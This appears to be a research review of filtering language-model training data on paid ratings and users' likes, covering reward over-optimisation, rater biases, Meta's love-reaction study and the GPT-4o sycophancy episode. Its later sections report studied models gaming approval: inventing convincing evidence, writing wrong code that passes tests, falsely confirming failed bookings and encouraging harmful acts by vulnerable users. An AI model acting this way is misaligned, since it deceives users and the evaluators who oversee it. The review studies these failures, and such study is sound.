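Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed. If those errors were also independent of quality, training hard on the reward should be harmless. Reward over-optimisation still happens, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality.

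The theorem describes a limit as t grows, which applies only loosely to a scale of 1 to 7. The cut-off cannot go above 7, no rating can be more than six points too high, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. The theorem becomes relevant if we imagine that raters form an impression with no upper limit and give a 7 to anything above t, so that raising t means giving fewer 7s. If a filter keeps between 5% and 50% of outputs, t is fairly low, and at low cut-offs average quality can rise with t even when the errors are heavy-tailed. With the tricked raters above, it keeps rising until only about 5% of outputs pass.

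### The case for a capped score

The ceiling on ratings helps because a model isn't rewarded for going beyond the cut-off. With an uncapped reward, a trick that earns an extremely high score beats every honest answer in its batch, whereas a top-score filter also lets through the honest answers rated 7.

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers makes this intuition precise. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by score, instead of always taking the best. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of choosing from the whole base distribution. This is because, as in one round of filtering, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can grow by at most that factor.

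*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilization as imitating only the best-scoring demonstrations, which is nearly what top-rated filtering does. The starting model is the base distribution, and the retention rate a corresponds to q. If a model writes manipulative answers 0.1% of the time and the filter keeps 25% of outputs, manipulative answers can make up at most 0.4% of the retained data, even if all of them get a 7. Best-of-4 has the same limit, because an answer can win at most four times as often as the model writes it.

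Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a similar protection in a different way in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal for the behaviour of a base model, and show that optimising the score can destroy this correlation and leave results worse than at the start. Staying close to the base model guards against this if closeness is measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared probability ratio minus 1. For a filter that keeps a fraction a of outputs, this divergence is at most 1/a − 1. One round that keeps 25% of outputs therefore cannot raise or lower average quality by more than √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations, measured on the starting model's outputs.

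Taylor's guarantee depends on which way the score errs. In Carey's version, true performance is the score plus a hidden term, and the base distribution must not do too badly on that term. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but not the ones the teacher often commits. If the hidden term is never positive and averages −k under the base distribution, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. This bound covers ratings that are too generous. Carey shows that if scores can also be far too low, as when raters punish an unwelcome truth, only imitating the base distribution still gives a guarantee.

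Carey also tried the method on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was, and the system trained to maximise that score stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers, which select only mildly on the score, achieved better true performance than score maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the game with a hopping robot, where the strictest quantilizer copied the best-scoring 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

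Repeated rounds weaken the protection because each round starts from the previous round's model. If every round keeps a share *a* of outputs, an output can become 1/*a*ᵏ times as likely after *k* rounds. At 25%, that is 4 times after one round and 1,024 times after five. The table continues the example in which manipulative answers start at 0.1% and always score 7, while other answers score 7 a quarter of the time.

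| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative answers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 20% | 51% |
| Share of 7s | 25% | 25% | 26% | 30% | 40% | 63% |

The cap still gives some protection, because an honest answer that always earned a 7 would become more common just as fast as the manipulative ones. With an uncapped score, the manipulative answers could score higher and spread faster. But honest answers to hard or unwelcome questions rarely get a 7 from everyone. A developer who watched only the ratings would see the share of 7s rise from 25% to 63%, just as it would if the answers were improving.

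## Which traits earn high ratings from paid raters?

A trait spreads under top-rated filtering if outputs that have it get a 7 more often than other outputs to the same prompt. Correctness spreads when raters can recognise it. Raters can also see whether an answer is long, well laid out, confident or in agreement with the user, and answers with these traits tend to get higher ratings.

Few studies report top ratings separately. Most report average scores or how often people chose one answer over another, and converting either into a share of 7s requires an assumption. Suppose raters' impressions of quality follow a normal distribution and a trait improves the impression by 0.2 standard deviations. If 10% of outputs without the trait get a 7, then 14% of outputs with it do. Keeping only the 7s therefore multiplies the ratio of outputs with the trait to outputs without it by 1.4 each round,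 and by more than five over five rounds. If half of the outputs without the trait get a 7, then 58% of those with it do, and the ratio grows by only 16% per round. So a strict filter amplifies a mild preference more than a lenient filter does. But some traits may raise the average without adding any 7s, as when correct spelling keeps an answer from getting a 2.

### Length and formatting

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives detailed estimates for absolute ratings. The data come from PRISM, in which 1,396 paid crowdworkers rated 29,347 opening answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared answers that the same person had scored for the same prompt, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

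An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points. Answers with one standard deviation more refusals or disclaimers about being an AI scored 2.14 points lower. Relevance, measured by the similarity between the answer's text and the prompt's, was associated with 3.69 more points. The typical gap between a person's highest and lowest scores for one prompt was 52 points, so length helps an answer but seldom decides its rating alone. Adding all twelve text features to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 19.5% to 25.6%.

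Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, which is closer to how a developer filters one starting model's outputs. Length still had the largest effect of the features reported, but that effect fell to 1.84 points. The weights estimated from the opening answers predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8% of these pairs. Much of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore disappear when one model writes all the candidates.

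PRISM dates from late 2023, and newer comparison data show the same preferences. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which of two answers showed more of a trait, then measured how often people had chosen that answer. Their measure is

strength = (2p − 1) × v,

where p is the share of agreement between the people's choices and the model's marks, and v is the share of pairs in which both picked one answer. It is zero if people ignore the trait and 1 if they always choose the answer with more of it.

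In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. Since v cannot exceed 1, experts chose the more verbose answer in at least 65% of the pairs with a clear verdict, and non-experts in at least 68%. The order was the same for structured formatting, with 0.22 to 0.23 for experts, 0.25 to 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Hiring experts instead of non-experts would therefore weaken these preferences only slightly, and replacing people with this judge would strengthen them.

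On Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers to their own prompts, the strengths were 0.17 for formatting, 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness. Two answers can be equally correct but differ in layout, which lowers the strength for correctness, so these figures don't show that visitors cared more about formatting than facts.

A reward model can turn a weak human preference into a strong one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, a collection of long answers to open questions. But when a reward model trained on those comparisons scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Best-of-8 with that reward model would therefore mostly choose long answers.

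The researchers then used this reward model for reinforcement learning, not filtering. Outputs grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the increase in reward came from higher scores among answers of similar length. When the researchers instead rewarded only closeness to a longer target length, simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. Outputs also grew under best-of-16 in AlpacaFarm, a simulation of preference training.

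But those judges did not prefer answers just for being longer. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model rewarded only for length won more often, with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model's answers became more descriptive as they got longer.

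### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers were to test whether raters still noticed the errors. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. One group of crowdworkers was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark errors. Other groups scored overall quality and assertiveness from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked some answers themselves. The table shows how often each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

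| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% in their figures could partly be chance, and they also knew the hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss for either reason. Several crowdworkers had checked each answer and the researchers generally used the most common verdict, so majority voting did not solve the problem.

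Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complex language at 0.53. A reasonable dislike of unhelpful answers may explain part of the correlation with assertiveness, because instructing the model to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In a separate part of the study, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other kind of error, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Filtering on such scores would therefore remove refusals much more reliably than false statements.

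Comparisons show the same pattern, though weakly. On Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues measured a strength of 0.10 for more confident statements and −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty.

### Agreement with the user

The evidence on sycophancy comes mainly from comparisons between pairs of answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

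A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions, each stated by an imaginary user who believed it. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a helpful answer that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because the raters did not necessarily share the user's belief, the experiment measures whether a convincing falsehood can fool a third party, not whether people reward answers that agree with their own opinions.

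PRISM offers a weak test of whether raters favour answers that agree with their views. In the later turns, Chen and colleagues found no sign that participants favoured answers whose text resembled their self-descriptions (−0.01 points). But similar wording is a poor measure of agreement, because an answer can endorse someone's politics without resembling their self-description.

Sharma and colleagues also tested best-of-n with the reward model used for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, without training on the result. Choosing from larger batches made the selected answers less likely to follow a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's error. For comparison, they added a request for truthfulness to the conversation the reward model scored, and selection then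 produced even less sycophancy. Best-of-n can therefore reduce sycophancy even with a reward model that sometimes prefers it, if the starting model is sycophantic enough.

The reward model did worse when the researchers instructed the starting model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers per prompt. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always took a truthful answer when one was available would have done so only about 25% of the time, so in roughly half of these cases the reward model passed over a truthful answer for a sycophantic one.

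More recent work suggests that human preferences are only part of the explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only on raw text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. This included versions that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so learning from comparisons cannot be the only cause. Models may have learned the habit from the fine-tuning examples, which is relevant here because filtering for top-rated outputs also trains models through supervised fine-tuning.

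Few studies have tested whether people recognise sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for not evaluating human perception. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in an experiment published after that paper rated sycophantic models higher in quality and trusted them more. People seeking advice about their own lives have more reason to enjoy agreement than paid raters reading strangers' questions.

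### Approval without correctness

If raters respond to signs of quality, training can improve those signs without improving quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with reinforcement learning. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

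The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
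|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. The question-answering model still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

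Filtering on these people's approval could start the same process, since the original model already produced some wrong answers that they approved. The process might be slower, because a filter can only select from what the model writes. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be.

This is one of the few studies with separate results for the top category. Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained, they gave 100% to more of its wrong answers to reading questions. Its wrong programs moved mainly into the 75% category, perhaps because the students evaluating them knew that hard programs often have hidden bugs. Keeping only answers rated 100% would therefore have protected less against misleading arguments than against misleading code. The researchers call these results preliminary, and their bonus scheme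 discouraged ratings of 50%, so the figures aren't true probabilities. Confidence ratings also differ from quality ratings, since a person can be certain that a dull answer is correct.

### Halo effects and satisficing

One long-standing explanation in survey research for ratings like these is the halo effect, in which one good feature, or a good overall impression, raises judgements of unrelated features. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. If raters think an answer is more accurate because it is well organised, their accuracy score is a poor measure of its accuracy.

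Hosking and colleagues found direct evidence of a negative halo effect, in which one bad feature of a model's output lowers ratings of its other features. They sometimes paired a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The misplaced answer should score badly on relevance but be no more likely than usual to contain false statements or contradict itself. Crowdworkers still rated it worse on both factual accuracy and self-consistency. The idea that an attractive feature raises an answer's rating to a 7 is an extrapolation from this result.

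In results from PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that participants saw longer answers as more "factual and informative", whereas the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to that judgement. This is consistent with a positive halo effect but doesn't prove one, since longer answers can contain more information.

Satisficing means settling for the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. A survey respondent may tick the first reasonable answer on a list. Similarly, a rater may read a model's output until it seems good enough for a 7 and stop before checking the facts, which favors traits that are visible at a glance.

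The evidence that raters settle for good-enough judgments of model outputs is indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which take effort to check. People who had just gone through a checklist of errors also gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. The other raters may never have looked for errors, but the checklist may also have changed what the first group cared about.

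Wen and colleagues found that readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after the model's training, and that programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Declining effort therefore cannot explain why they approved more wrong answers. Satisficing could still have contributed, because a program that passes a handful of tests can be approved if raters stop checking there, even if they check as much as before. A proper test would vary raters' time or pay and measure whether long or confident answers lose their advantage.

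### When the trait is a sign of real quality

A developer might reply that raters are right to like these traits, because longer answers can explain more, headings help readers find things, and confidence is appropriate when the answer is correct. When Hosking and colleagues checked the answers in their study themselves, they found fewer factual errors in those written in complex language (18.6%) than in simple language (25.0%).

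PRISM provides evidence that people rate long answers highly partly because they want long answers. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and only 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ratings. That would be unlikely if length merely tricked people into giving high scores.

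The simplest way to separate a trait from the quality it accompanies is to compare outputs that are alike in the trait, as Singhal and colleagues did when they grouped answers by length. Another way is to balance the training data. Using technical questions from Stack Exchange, the same researchers discarded comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model. Reinforcement learning with that model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203. Simulated judges preferred these shorter answers 57% of the time to the 257-token answers from ordinary training. On WebGPT, however, balancing left a reward model that predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Chatbot Arena has since introduced statistical controls for style and sentiment in its rankings.

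A third method uses an independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, wanted to know whether language models overrate their own answers or simply write better ones. They compared nine models' scores with those of trained human annotators on more than 5,000 answers. Applied to a trait such as length, the core of their method would be

rating = α + β × independent quality + γ × trait + error.

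Here α is a constant, β measures how closely ratings follow quality, and γ is the bonus for the trait among equally good outputs. In the original study, the trait was whether the model rating the answer had also written it, and γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but negative for Llama 3 8B.

The estimate of γ depends on how quality is measured. If the independent annotators also like long answers, γ will be too small, because their quality scores already include that bias. If their scores contain random errors and longer answers really are better, γ will be too large, because it will include quality differences that the scores missed. For a top-rated filter, the most useful version would replace the rating on the left side of the equation with the probability of getting a 7. This would show whether long, confident or agreeable outputs pass the filter more often than others of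 equal quality, which average scores and pairwise choices don't show.

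## What does filtering on users' likes select for?

A like works as a rating scale with a single category, the top box, and volunteers decide when to use it. Paid raters score every output they are given, but most users never rate anything. If user u sends prompt x and gets answer y, the chance that the answer reaches the training data is

P(like | u, x, y) = P(reacts | u, x, y) × P(positive | reacts, u, x, y).

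The first factor is 1 for a paid rater, but for users it is tiny and varies with the person, the topic and the point in the conversation.

In an example with invented numbers, 90% of users are pleased with a chatbot's answers to tax questions, but only one pleased user in 2,000 clicks "like". Its warm goodbyes please only 60% of users, but one pleased user in 200 clicks "like". A goodbye is then 6.7 times as likely to get a like as a tax answer. If the chatbot writes 95 tax answers for every 5 goodbyes, goodbyes make up 26% of the liked messages, even though the tax answers please users more often.

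### Who reacts, and when

Cider Chat, a coding assistant, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that a sample of 372 users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%. Many more users showed what they thought in their next message, for instance by thanking the assistant for fixing an error, but a filter based on thumbs ratings doesn't use those messages.

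People who react tend to be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated such raters and found that their average thumbs rating differed from the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strongly the simulation favoured one kind of reaction. A statistical model came within 4 to 13 points, but it required prior information about how often positive ratings arrive and how heavily negative ones outweigh them. A developer could use such a correction to estimate how good a model is on each topic, but it wouldn't identify the good answers that nobody rated, which would still be missing from the training data.

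*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 563,612 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of those ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. Because approval was so high, keeping only the liked conversations could make any one kind at most 1.25 times as common (1/0.798), even if users always liked it. Users' choice of which conversations to rate can change the mix much more. If they rate one kind ten times as often as the average, its share of the rated data is ten times its share of all traffic.

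The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. In the Claude data, the monthly share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% the following October. Software development shrank as a share of rated conversations, while topics such as mental health and personal relationships grew. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people give feedback about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation take up more of the sample. A developer who filtered on likes throughout that year would have unintentionally trained on a growing share of conversations about personal topics.

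### Love reactions at Meta

The most detailed account of training on likes comes from Meta. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. Love reactions clustered in conversations where users bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly.

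The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users would stay. Among users who reacted on their first day, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations are adjusted for factors such as how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they don't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

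Meta then trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. Loved messages made up 10% of the examples, far more than in real use, and every message without a heart counted as a negative example. The reward model ranked a loved message above an unloved one 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom react warmly to them. Removing unsafe examples from its training data hardly helped.

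Predicting hearts is therefore possible, but even a good prediction is a poor measure of accuracy. Han and colleagues expected P[Love] to improve only tone and style.

To train the chatbot itself, Han and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For about 10,000 steps, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked one, and they updated the language model on the chosen answer. The core of this method, which they call reinforcement learning, is repeated best-of-4. Unlike a plain filter on likes, it also penalizes drift from the starting model and uses separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, each with its own prompts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, tried three weights for love, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

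| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise, from roughly 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to nearly 19%.

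Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has an arbitrary zero point, since it comes from a reward model trained on comparisons. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points implies that raters would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions, even though both still had a safety reward.

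The clearest change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Answer length hardly changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained for love reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The aggressive version said goodbye too often, and started using phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" where nobody was leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye after each message. In another comparison, it replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

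Keeping only the messages that users hearted would double the share of messages that say goodbye in the training data after one round. If goodbyes had the same advantage on every prompt, three rounds would raise their share from 0.72% to about 5.6%. But much of that advantage probably comes from when goodbyes are sent, because people who are leaving are more likely both to press the heart and to receive a goodbye. Extra examples of goodbyes sent to departing users need not change how a model answers anyone else. They become a problem if a reward model, or a language model trained on the examples, learns to favor goodbyes regardless of context, which leads to goodbyes for users who have just arrived.

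In a side experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from separate likes and dislikes instead of comparisons. They took a set of paired answers, randomly kept one from each pair and labelled it good or bad. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. This suggests that the lack of a direct comparison is a minor problem. But every answer in the experiment had a label, so it did not test what happens when users choose which answers to label.

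### Approval and regret

A person may like an answer before finding out whether it was good advice. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave people worse at understanding or running their own lives. It describes three kinds. An AI assistant might confirm a user's false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. It might make moral judgements for the user, such as by calling a partner toxic. Or it might take over personal decisions, such as by writing a message to a loved one that the user sends unchanged.

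Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Among the rated Claude conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds. The pattern was similar across topics.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values. The signs of these last two harms often included regret, such as a user saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me". Users who say they regret the advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so the low approval partly follows from how these harms were defined. People with false beliefs usually don't know the beliefs are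 false, so they have no reason to withhold a like. Filtering on likes would therefore remove some advice that goes wrong before the user rates it, but almost no convincing falsehoods.

The evidence has several weaknesses. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, not single responses. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference could determine whether a conversation was counted, because the analysis of approval included moderate potential and left out mild. In the rated data, fewer than one conversation in ten showed moderate or severe potential. The results are a warning about what likes reward, but they don't establish that users prefer being misled.

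Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a developer's preference model, meaning a reward model trained on preferences, shares this tendency. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for a disempowering response, such as a user asking to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew such responses from a smaller model instructed to be validating and decisive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and the researchers applied best-of-n with three selectors. One was a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The other two were artificial selectors, one that always chose disempowering responses when it could and one that always avoided them when it could. These showed how far selection could move the rate in either direction.

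Using Anthropic's standard preference model to choose from more responses left the rate of disempowering responses roughly unchanged. Filtering with that model would probably not change the rate much, whereas the thumbs data suggest that filtering directly on users' likes would raise it. The preference model was therefore safer than raw likes in this respect, at least on invented prompts chosen to be difficult.

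The paper prints four pairs of answers in which the preference model favoured the disempowering one:

| Situation | Score of disempowering answer | Score of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| An overwhelmed user asks what to do first | 0.838 | −0.139 |
| A parent asks about a toddler's tantrum | 1.246 | 0.559 |
| A divorcing father asks how to handle his daughter's outburst | 1.852 | 1.226 |
| A user hesitates to message a roommate | 1.026 | 0.626 |

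In one pair, both answers give much the same advice to an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Each recommends food and then a return to work, but the answer with the lower score adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The more direct answer seems to do little harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether it included such a phrase, and sometimes classified responses differently for no apparent reason. They also say that people's preference for direct answers could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

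### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

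OpenAI used reinforcement learning here rather than filtering, so thumbs-down ratings counted too. The same update also changed the model's use of memory and fresh data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The episode therefore can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The role of the main reward is still relevant to filtering. On OpenAI's account, training on likes caused harm when other signals no longer restrained its effect, and a filter that uses only likes has no other signals.

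Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and tracked measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user signals. If a developer uses likes both to select outputs and to judge the new model, a rise in flattery looks like progress at both stages.

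### When only a few users are vulnerable

An assistant can learn to treat users differently based on what it knows about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played each user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Their main method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely, so it is reward training rather than filtering.

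The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In one setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and wanted encouragement. After a few rounds of training, the assistant encouraged them. One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her idea of selling medicine from the pharmacy was clever. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and the assistant learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

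Most real users would not reward encouragement to steal, so the researchers ran the first setting again with only a minority of "vulnerable" users who would. The assistant could read background notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately. In a version with equal numbers of each, it learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour, without notes that mentioned gullibility.

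Such a small group can matter under filtering as well. The selection formula compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and here the prompt includes what the model knows about the user, so the opinions of the other 98% don't affect which answers are selected for vulnerable users. Vulnerable users may also be over-represented in the training data. If a filter kept the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, and every conversation with the vulnerable 2% passed, they would supply 32% of the examples.

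Williams and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. In early experiments, they tried top-rated filtering, using supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations. They report results similar to KTO's, but learning was slower and less reliable, so they switched to KTO. They don't give separate figures for the filtered version or say whether it also learned to target a 2% minority.

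The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers concede this, and also that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings. That condition is easier to accept because Claude conversations in which users had taken up false beliefs received above-average approval. Paid raters are harder to exploit, because a model normally has no information about the person who will score its answer and can take advantage only of weaknesses that many raters share.

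This targeting is also hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, harmful behaviour often became less common. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which was a subtler way to avoid bad ratings.

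### How developers use likes now

OpenAI still collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people who have opted out of training can still rate a response, and that doing so can make the entire conversation available for training. OpenAI can train only on the conversations these users chose to rate, so their data are entirely self-selected.

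Meta now relies on likes less than its love-reaction study might suggest. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether users would give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It ended up using only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions to help select examples for rejection sampling, because they performed most consistently. Meta based the main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of responses because it found user behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering.

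People often give a heart as they leave, so selecting for hearts favours messages that end a conversation, while selecting for continuation favours messages that prolong it. Continuation would therefore count against an answer so complete that the user had nothing more to ask. Neither signal directly measures whether the answer was good, though continuation suits a product whose stated goal is engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, and the amount active users engaged rose by up to 19.4%.

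Meta takes the best of n responses to each prompt and adds it to the training data only if its score reaches an absolute threshold. Nie and colleagues also compare the length, formatting and emoji use of accepted and rejected responses to check whether the filter selects for style.

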